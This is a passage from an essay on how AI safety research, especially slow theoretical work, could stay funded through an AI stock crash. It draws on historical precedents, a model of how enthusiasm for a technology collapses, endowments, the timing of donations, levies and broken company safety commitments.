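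The programme outlived the boom. Biotechnology shares crashed in March 2000, and the public project finished the sequence in 2003. A year later, the institute began funding centres for research on ethical, legal and social questions. Anstice and Kaufman (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of NHGRI’s Centers for Excellence in ELSI Research*, count eleven full centres, each with four to ten years of funding and roughly 10 to 25 investigators. The centre scheme ended in 2024, but it had given teams time to work on slow questions after most of the excitement was over. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the 5 percent share at $23.53 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

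It is harder to say what the money achieved. ELSIhub, which serves researchers in the field, credits them with a strong body of scholarship that has informed genetics. Some critics expected the programme to be little more than public relations, because researchers who depended on the genome budget wouldn't criticise the project that funded them. Critics also said the programme had little effect on policy. In 1996 the head of the genome institute appointed a committee to evaluate it. The ELSI Evaluation Committee's *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended that a separate federal advisory committee develop public policy on genetics.

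A later review committee, whose report NHGRI published, found that the programme's research was only partly related to the needs of the institute's other projects. The committee strongly supported this independence because it let the programme raise issues that didn't yet concern the institute's scientists. This may be the most encouraging part of the story for slow safety research, because the researchers depended on the genome institute for money but could still choose questions of no immediate use to it.

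A legal requirement protected the genome project's ethics money from changes of mood. Radio astronomers had no such protection and lost military funding as enthusiasm for space faded. But the crash of 2000 did not test the requirement severely, because federal spending on the genome project kept rising. A fixed share also falls with the budget it comes from. If an AI company devoted 5 percent of its research spending to slow safety work and then cut that spending by 80 percent, funding for the safety work would also fall by 80 percent.

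### When promises fail

AI researchers have lost credibility before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had produced far less than its supporters had promised. The government then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also cut back on AI research, partly because results were disappointing and partly because Congress had told the military to concentrate on research with a clear military use.

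Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and often failed in unfamiliar situations. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, partly because cheaper general-purpose machines had come to match their performance, and DARPA soon cut its AI budget again. Some researchers stopped calling their work AI to keep getting grants.

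These cuts also hurt people who had promised very little. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1990s, but a few groups kept working on them with modest support. Slow research can survive a loss of credibility on that scale, but we can't learn anything about the good ideas researchers abandoned by looking at the ones that survived.

The Human Brain Project lost much of its credibility within two years but kept its funding for ten. It was one of the two projects chosen over FuturICT for a European Commission grant in January 2013. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Many neuroscientists thought this was impossible with existing knowledge. In July 2014, hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's management and narrow aims and threatened a boycott.

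A mediation committee called for major changes, and Markram lost control of the project in 2015. Its new leaders put more emphasis on shared tools, such as brain atlases and a computing platform called EBRAINS. The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. It had spent about €600 million, well below the headline €1 billion, but the researchers had ten years to work and left behind tools that others could use.

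The Commission's long commitment is a mixed precedent for slow safety research. It protected many scientists when their founder's promise failed, but it also kept money in a project that many other neuroscientists thought was badly designed. A donor who commits to a safety theory for ten years takes the same risk.

### Why believers may all turn at once

*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) presents a mathematical model of how enthusiasm for an innovation can grow steadily and then collapse. It belongs to the research that Sornette's social bubble hypothesis started. In the model, favourable reports about a new technology go into a shared pool, and the number of reports in the pool measures people's expectations. Experts keep rereading the reports, always starting with the one that has waited longest.

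Reports arrive at a rate λ, and experts read them at a faster rate μ. If a report has waited for less than a time T, it still looks good and the expert puts it back at the end of the queue. If it has waited longer, the technology's faults have had time to show, so the expert throws it away.

Suppose 10 reports arrive each month, experts read 30 a month and T is six months. At first, experts put every report back, so the pool grows by 10 a month. After 18 months it holds 180 reports, and a new one waits 180 / 30 = 6 months. From then on, new reports turn bad before anyone reads them again. But experts are still reading older reports that look good, so the pool grows for another six months, to 240.

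The bad reports then reach the front of the queue. Experts throw away 30 a month while only 10 arrive, so the pool shrinks by 20 a month. The total fall and the time it takes are:

**Fall = μ × T = 30 × 6 = 180 reports**

**Time = μ × T / (μ − λ) = 180 / 20 = 9 months**

Expectations take two years to peak, then fall by three quarters in nine months. Faults have been accumulating for months before the peak, but people haven't yet gone back to check for them, so the fall begins without anything new going wrong.

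A constant supply of good news can turn a sudden collapse into a slow decline. Starting from the low point, expectations fall faster than they rise only if experts read reports more than twice as fast as new ones arrive. If experts read only 12 reports a month, the fall takes three years.

Hashemi and colleagues don't test their model against data on a real technology, and some of the collapse comes from their assumptions. For example, reports in the model can get worse with age but never better, whereas supporters of slow research hope that an unpromising theory will look better after ten years. The useful part of the model is the delay. If many safety groups make five-year promises in the same excited year, their donors will check those promises at about the same time. Many groups could then disappoint their donors at once, even if they work on unrelated methods.

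### Experts who bet on fast progress

In *Bubble Politics* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that a market crash would cause a loss of credibility even if AI kept improving. Nobody can invest in AI progress itself, only in particular companies and data centres, and some of these bets contradict each other. For example, some investors expect a few countries to run AI for the whole world, while others expect every country to build its own data centres. They can't all be right, so some will lose money even if AI transforms the economy.

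Political reactions could make those losses worse. AI companies need governments to buy their products, approve their data centres and keep regulation light. If falling share prices make AI look like a fad, politicians may withdraw some of this support, which would give investors another reason to sell.

Most experts on advanced AI built their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected. After a crash, politicians could conclude that these experts were wrong. Leicht thinks policies against catastrophic risks would be especially vulnerable, because they often depend on believing the boldest forecasts. Populists who want to punish the technology industry could also use the crash as an excuse to ignore more careful advice.

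Leicht doubts that experts can protect themselves by adding caveats now, because opponents would treat the caveats as proof that the bubble was about to burst. He advises those whose standing depends on fast progress to keep quiet after a crash and return when interest picks up. That may work for a commentator with another income, but a research charity that has to raise next year's salaries can't stay quiet for two years.

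Some of what Leicht described has happened. American chipmakers' shares fell sharply in 2026 while AI models kept improving quickly. But safety advocates don't seem to have lost their audience, since Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread widely while those shares were falling. Critics in government attacked the advocates for spreading fear and for their donors' influence, rather than for expecting too much from AI.

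This doesn't refute Leicht, because the market fall never looked like the end of the boom. Experts who expected fast progress have mostly been right, so their reputations have barely been tested. Forecasts of short timelines, like Kokotajlo's and Patel's, have put more of their credibility at risk. If AI matches the best human experts in 2034 instead of by 2030, these forecasters will have been nearly right about one of the most important events in history, but politicians may have stopped listening to them in 2031.

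Slow research is less exposed to failed forecasts because it doesn't depend on a particular date. A mathematician could truthfully tell donors that if advanced AI arrives later, the theory is more likely to be ready in time. But donors may have given money because forecasts of its imminent arrival frightened them, and some will relax when those forecasts fail. The funding cuts after the Lighthill report also suggest that funders don't always distinguish people who made bold promises from others in the same field.

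### How a crash could help

A crash could also help safety research. AI companies would have less money for capability research, skilled people would lose their jobs or leave, and the price of computing power would probably fall.

The 2022 collapse provided few of these benefits because it hit a cryptocurrency donor, FTX, while AI companies were still growing. Safety researchers who lost FTX grants could take well-paid jobs at those companies. After a crash in AI, some people might instead move from AI companies to nonprofits. AI companies pay partly in shares, so their job offers would lose value even if salaries stayed the same, and nonprofits could compete more easily.

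Suppose that an interpretability team spends half its budget on pay and half on computing power. After a severe crash, pay falls by 20 percent and the price of computing power by 60 percent. Work that used to cost $100 now costs:

**0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $40 = $60**

If a team that studies large models has its budget cut to 44 percent of its old level, but the same work now costs 60 percent as much, it can still do 44 / 60, or about 73 percent, of its earlier work. For a group of theorists that spends everything on pay, costs fall only to 80 percent, so the same budget cut leaves it able to do 44 / 80, or 55 percent. Cheap chips would therefore help the Alignment Research Center's theorists much less than a team that studies large models.

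The greatest benefit of a crash could be more time for safety research, but Leicht expects a shorter delay in AI progress than one might hope. In 2025, he thought companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years' computing power, and that many of their best researchers cared more about the mission than the pay. He therefore expected the leading developers to lose some chips and staff but keep making progress. Since then, the boom has come to rely much more on borrowing. Panicking lenders could halt work on half-built data centres, so a severe crash might now delay progress more than Leicht expected.

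Leicht also thinks a small crash could improve AI policy, as long as serious people keep their credibility. Politicians who judge AI mainly by its products can overlook dangerous systems that companies use internally. If politicians stopped treating disappointing products as evidence that AI is harmless, researchers could argue more calmly for work that takes ten years.

### A mild fall and a severe one

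The table compares two falls in AI shares, using the earlier example of a $1 billion safety budget that gets 70 percent of its money from AI holdings. The falls in pay are guesses. The last row assumes that slow research starts with a 20 percent chance of finishing in time and shows how high that chance would have to rise to make up for the lost work.

| | Mild fall | Severe fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI holdings | 30% | 80% |
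| Safety budget left | $790 million | $440 million |
| Fall in researchers' pay | 5% | 20% |
| Work the budget buys, at the old pay | $832 million | $550 million |
| Chance of finishing in time needed to break even | 24% | 36% |

A mild fall would probably do slow research little harm. Donors with money in reserve could cover the gap, as Open Philanthropy did after a much larger loss in 2022. If they did, even a slight delay in capability research would leave slow research better off. Few politicians would see a 30 percent fall as proof that AI had failed, especially if the models kept improving. The main danger is that more selective donors would drop the projects hardest to judge.

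A severe fall is more likely to do harm, at least for the first few years. Donations could shrink within months, while AI companies would keep the chips they had already bought. Donors would also be much less able to increase their giving, and politicians would have a reason to doubt anyone who had predicted rapid progress. For slow research to end up no worse off, its chance of finishing in time would have to almost double.

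If a crash held back AI for several years, the public might be safer even if the research field shrank. But the extra years would help only groups that still existed. If a team breaks up in the first year of a crash, cheaper chips in the third year won't bring it back. A ten-person team that loses five people may also be unable to do half the work, because the people who leave take knowledge that nobody has written down.

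## Funding arrangements that could outlast the boom

A research team can get through the first year of a crash if its donors sold their AI shares beforehand. The donors could put the proceeds into an endowment, which invests a gift and spends a small part of it each year. A $5 billion endowment that pays out 4 percent gives researchers $200 million a year. If the endowment stays in AI shares and they fall by 80 percent, the same 4 percent comes to $40 million.

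### Selling shares early

Selling means missing out on the gain if the shares triple. The table shows the field's total yearly budget when this endowment is added to the earlier example, in which 70 percent of a $1 billion safety budget comes from AI holdings.

| | Endowment keeps its AI shares | Endowment sells them first |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares triple | $3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| AI shares fall by 80 percent | $480 million | $640 million |

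Selling the shares reduces the field's budget by 13 percent in the good case, when it has plenty of money anyway, and increases it by a third in the bad case. Safety donors gain more from selling than ordinary investors do because so many other safety donors own the same shares.

The OpenAI Foundation, the largest fund of this kind, has hardly begun to sell its shares. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It started that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million, whereas 4 percent of its assets would have been $6.7 billion. Its giving has since sped up. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's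 *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The foundation says it wants to fund "foundational research" on preventing safety problems, so long-term safety research could get some of this money.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it, the Associated Press reports. That addresses their conflict of interest, but the money still depends on Anthropic's share price unless the nonprofit sells the stake.

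Most of Anthropic's staff and founders can't sell their shares yet. Canelakes estimates that the company's Public Benefit Fund, the staff's pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion on the day it listed and $144 billion four days later. Donors who are waiting could decide now to sell a fixed number of shares every month once the restrictions lift. They would miss the highest price, but they wouldn't have to guess when the price had peaked.

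A permanent endowment is poorly suited to research with a deadline. If the $5 billion earns 4 percent a year, the trustees could pay out about $450 million a year by spending all of it over fifteen years, compared with $200 million a year if they spent only the returns. The ten researchers need far less money. About $25 million, invested at 4 percent, would pay them a combined $3 million at the start of each year for ten years, as long as their salaries didn't rise.

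### Giving now or later

Donors who have sold their shares still have to decide when to spend the money. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argues for spending it before Anthropic's donors arrive. If a charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, someone with $200,000 could give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9 percent, but next year's by only 1 percent. Early money also helps a charity hire and train people so that it can use a larger gift later.

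Kaufman admitted that Anthropic might fail or take years to go public. One commenter estimated a 50 percent chance that it would never go public. It did so less than a year later, but many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the argument still holds for a few months.

The argument is weaker for slow research. A donor who pays for a team's first year, expecting richer donors to pay for the next nine, is relying on the boom. FTX's grantees relied on a similar expectation when they hired people.

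The economist Philip Trammell makes the case for patience. If you invest $1,000 at 5 percent instead of giving it away, your successors will have well over $100,000 in a century and about $17 million in two, as 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* points out. A contributor to the discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* gives an example in which waiting wins. A poor country will stagnate for 200 years unless somebody helps. Spending $1 million now has a 1 percent chance of starting growth, while investing it for a century and then spending it has a 4 percent chance. Multiplying each chance by the years of growth that it would bring forward gives:

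**Now: 0.01 × 200 = 2 years. Later: 0.04 × 100 = 4 years.**

Holding money back to spend later works better when the problem will still exist in a century, but money held back for AI safety may arrive after the systems it was meant to make safe have been built.

*Investing to Give*, a report by the charity Founders Pledge, names three things that decide the matter. *Investing to Give* looks at how much the money grows, whether it still goes to a good cause at the end, and how much good a dollar does then compared with now. A donor can multiply them:

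**Value of waiting = R × P × C**

Money invested for ten years at 5 percent grows to 1.63 times its original amount, so R is 1.63. If there is an 80 percent chance that the money stays with its purpose, P is 0.8. Waiting then beats giving now if C is above 0.77. Ege Erdil's forecast implies up to a 50 percent chance that AI will have automated human work within about fourteen years. A donor who thinks there is an even chance that research paid for in ten years will come too late should set C at no more than 0.5. The product of R, P and C is then at most 0.65, so giving now is better. The money would have to grow to at least two and a half times its original amount for waiting to match giving now.

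Some people expect AI shares to do much better than that. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly earn ten to a hundred times their money, according to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. He would spend most of it during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, because charities could then employ AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. In a draft, he suggests that a large donor might give away only 5 percent before the end of 2029.

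The funding platform Manifund thinks the figure should be 30 to 50 percent. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Manifund replies that future donors mostly own AI shares already. A billion dollars might be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If a donor saves it and every AI fortune grows tenfold, that donor will have $10 billion, but others may be giving away a trillion dollars a year. Manifund also argues that new groups take time to become effective, and that handing the problem to AI systems once they are powerful sounds a lot like letting AI take over.

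Manifund has the stronger argument for slow research. MacAskill concedes that his plan could fail if spending well depends on lessons that people can learn only through successive real-world trials. AI might one day do ten years of theoretical work in a single year, but somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the result, and the theory was supposed to help with that decision. MacAskill's plan also requires the donor to keep the AI shares, so a crash could leave the donor with neither the research nor the money.

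How fast to spend a fund depends on when AI is expected to make the money irrelevant. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, has a charitable fund and wants to give equal amounts each year until that unknown date. Under a related rule, donors who think each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the chance that the money stops mattering that year. The share is about 5 percent if there is an even chance of this happening by 2040, and about 16 percent if there is an even chance by 2030. MacAskill's figure works out at less than 2 percent a year and Manifund's at 11 to 21 percent.

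Donors could fund safety research on different schedules. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models funders who differ in patience but care about the same public good. In the simplest version, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones do all the late spending. This suggests that excited donors could pay for AI safety research during the boom while patient donors keep a reserve for afterwards. The reserve should be held outside AI shares, which would probably lose value when the boom ends and researchers need the money.

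### Finding enough good projects

Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." One reason is that only a few dozen people evaluate AI safety grants. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, agreed that its technical safety team had given too little because it couldn't hire enough qualified staff. But when the team looked for projects it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to start. More grantmakers alone would not fix that, because somebody has to pay people to develop ideas before there is a project to evaluate.

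The political theorist Rob Reich says that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, finish giving in their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff. They can usually have only two of the three. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich suggests that they hand their money to an organisation such as Coefficient Giving, which has about 180 staff. This would get money to researchers sooner but make the field even more dependent on one funder's judgement.

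Many donors will put off deciding where to give. Fortune (2026) describes newly rich people who feel overwhelmed and either give to the first credible group with a good pitch or open a donor-advised fund. Reich calls these funds a scandal because the law sets no minimum payout and the firms that run them earn fees for as long as the money stays in them. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving is less worried, and believes they pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich answers that the average could be that high even if some funds pay out nothing for decades.

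A donor-advised fund could help pay for slow research, because the donor can't take the money back after a crash. If the fund sells the donated shares and buys safer investments, it works like a small endowment. It fails only if the donor never recommends any grants.

Prizes need fewer grantmakers, because the funder judges results instead of proposals. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people to space twice within two weeks, and the competing teams together spent more than $100 million. Prizes suit people who already have backers, but they don't support a mathematician who needs an income through ten years of work.

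### Paying in advance

A donor can also protect researchers by paying for several years upfront. A team that would otherwise need five two-year grants in a row, and may well miss one, could keep working through a bad year on the stock market if it had ten years' money in its own account. One contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests this kind of long-term funding for groups that may have to criticise their donors, or a contract that gives someone independent a say before a donor can refuse to renew.

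Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had the temperament for patient funding. In the 1930s he put most of his budget into using physics and chemistry to study living things, a field he named "molecular biology" in 1938. He had little to show for it in the early years. According to FreakTakes, a newsletter about the history of research, almost no large philanthropy would allow such a bet today, and most people who tried it would become impatient, get scared or lose their jobs. Weaver's money came from a rich foundation that trusted him, not from a bubble. However, people rarely write about foundation officers whose patient bets failed.

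Paying in advance fails when the funder has chosen badly. A team with ten years of funding can spend seven of them on a theory that its own members no longer believe in. A rolling grant reduces that risk. The funder promises five years of support and decides each year whether to add another. If the funder loses faith after the first year, the team still has four years to finish its work, find another funder or write down what it has learned. The funder must set aside all five years of money at the start, or it may be unable to keep its promise, as happened with the FTX Future Fund.

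Prepaid computing power is usually a worse deal than prepaid salaries. If its price falls by 30 percent a year, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $170,000 in five years. Researchers would do better to keep the cash and buy computing power when they need it. Buying early makes sense if they expect a shortage, or if an AI company offers them chips that it would never sell. But if a company that issued prepaid credits goes bankrupt, the researchers will have to claim what they are owed alongside its other creditors.

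### What became of two company promises

In 2023, OpenAI promised its team working on superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, to be used over four years. OpenAI had the resources to keep the promise, but it broke up the team within a year, and the team reportedly never got its share.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 percent of it after four years. A company could protect its researchers in both a boom and a crash by promising a fixed amount or a fixed share, whichever was larger, since the share would grow in a boom and the fixed amount wouldn't fall in a crash.

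In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and the organisers of the November statement against the company cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

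What Anthropic did was reasonable in one respect, since a company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to rivals who may be less careful, and the danger may hardly fall. But that was equally true in 2023, when the promise helped the company win trust. The only changes were that its rivals had become stronger and it had more to lose by keeping the promise.

Neither company had given anyone else the power to enforce its promise. OpenAI's researchers couldn't sue for the chips they were promised, and nobody outside Anthropic could order a pause. The pledge by Anthropic's founders has the same weakness because they can revoke it. A company that wants people to rely on its support for slow research can hand over the money now, or sign a contract that gives a university the right to collect it. If it does neither, researchers are relying on the company still wanting to keep its promise later.

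### Audits, levies and fixed shares

Laws can make companies pay even when they no longer want to. Illinois is the first American state to require large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A crash in AI shares wouldn't end that requirement, though legislators could repeal it.

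The federal government has acted sooner, but through a voluntary White House accord that a company in financial trouble could abandon. Under the accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must hire their auditors before they know the standards.

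Both measures pay for compliance. An auditor uses existing methods to check what a company is doing now, and has no reason to employ someone whose theory might work in ten years. Audits could still help research indirectly. If auditors need a tool that finds hidden faults in a neural network, an interpretability team can sell them one, and will have customers every year regardless of enthusiasm for AI. This wouldn't yet help the Alignment Research Center's theorists, who have nothing to sell until their method works on large networks.

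A levy could pay for the theorists directly. It would also deal with the externality, because the companies that create the danger would pay for research that protects everyone else. Charles Jones raised the idea of taxing AI chips. A levy of 0.1 percent on the $732.5 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet expect to invest this year would raise about $730 million, several times what Coefficient's technical safety team gave away in 2025.

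If the government spent the levy as it came in, research would rise and fall with the boom. Saving the money would work better, because research could then continue after the boom ended. Three years at the present rate would bring in $2.2 billion, enough to pay for $200 million of research a year for eleven years, even without interest.

A government might collect an AI levy but fail to spend the money. From 1983 the United States charged nuclear power companies a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to pay for the disposal of their waste. It stopped in 2014, after a court ruled that the government couldn't justify the fee without a plan for the waste. By then, tens of billions of dollars were unspent. An AI levy would need a body with the staff and legal power to make grants from the first year.

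The other proposal is to reserve a fixed share of research budgets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan's model suggests that a regulator would lose little by fixing a share before anyone knows how productive the research will be.

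The companies would have a strong incentive to relabel existing work as safety research instead of changing what they research. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as either safety research or product development. The genome project avoided much of this problem because its 5 percent went to lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, whose work was easy to distinguish from DNA sequencing. AI companies could avoid it by paying their share into an outside fund, but this would effectively be a levy.

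| Arrangement | What it pays for | After an 80 percent fall in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Compliance | Continue for companies the law still covers |
| White House accord | Compliance | Companies may withdraw |
| Levy, spent at once | Research, if the law says so | Falls by 80 percent |
| Levy, saved in a fund | Research, if the law says so | Earlier savings keep paying |
| Fixed share of research budgets | Whatever the company calls safety | Falls with the budget |

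Of these arrangements, a levy whose proceeds are saved in a fund is the best for slow research and the hardest to enact. Companies have accepted audits partly because audits cost them little, but they would fight a levy. The politicians most likely to pass one are those who already worry about AI, so even this arrangement needs some enthusiasm or alarm to get started.

### Raising money without overselling

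Until such a levy exists, researchers have to persuade donors, and bold promises are persuasive. Suppose one group promises to make AI safe within five years and raises $10 million a year. Another promises to find out whether a method works on slightly larger networks and raises $4 million a year. If the first group's donors lose patience and leave after three years, it raises $30 million in total, while the second group raises $40 million if it lasts ten years. But if the first group keeps its donors for more than four years, it raises more than the second, so overselling can be a sensible plan for a group that thinks only of its own budget.

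A group that oversells its research keeps the money, but the harm falls largely on others because people trust the whole field less. After the Lighthill report, British researchers who had promised very little lost their funding along with those who had promised a great deal. This is another externality, and asking researchers to be modest won't remove it while donors reward overselling.

Staged goals make modesty easier to sell. The ten researchers could divide their $30 million project into four stages of $7.5 million each and agree to stop at the first failure. If each stage has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole project has only a 6 percent chance, which sounds hopeless. But the donor will usually stop early, so the average cost is:

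**$7.5 million × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) ≈ $14 million**

The donor gets the same 6 percent chance for less than half the price, and the researchers can truthfully say that the first stage has an even chance of working. The Alignment Research Center could do something similar by naming the size of network it hopes to understand next and the result that would make it give up.

Funding research in stages can also ruin slow work if the funder chooses the wrong stages. Reich complains about philanthropists who give a grantee a year, demand measurable results and refuse a second grant if there are none. A theory may take five years to produce anything useful. A good first stage therefore tests whether the idea holds up in a small case, and later stages test whether it is useful. If no such small test exists, the donor must either pay for the full ten years in advance or not fund the work.

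Publishing failures is harder still. It saves other groups from repeating a dead end, but it also gives donors a reason to leave. Berger says that Coefficient expects perhaps 1 percent of the bets in such a portfolio to produce all of its value. A funder who believes that could promise that a well-documented failure won't count against the next application. The funder could also judge applicants by what they have already done. One contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests asking for new work on the problem before giving any money, since an original analysis is harder to fake than enthusiasm.

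Groups that make modest promises will probably raise less than those that make bold ones while the boom lasts, because a newly rich donor who hears both pitches has little reason to prefer the group that expects to fail. Modesty becomes an advantage after a crash, when donors check what each group promised. A modest group has to survive until then, so it needs several years of funding in reserve even more than its rivals do.
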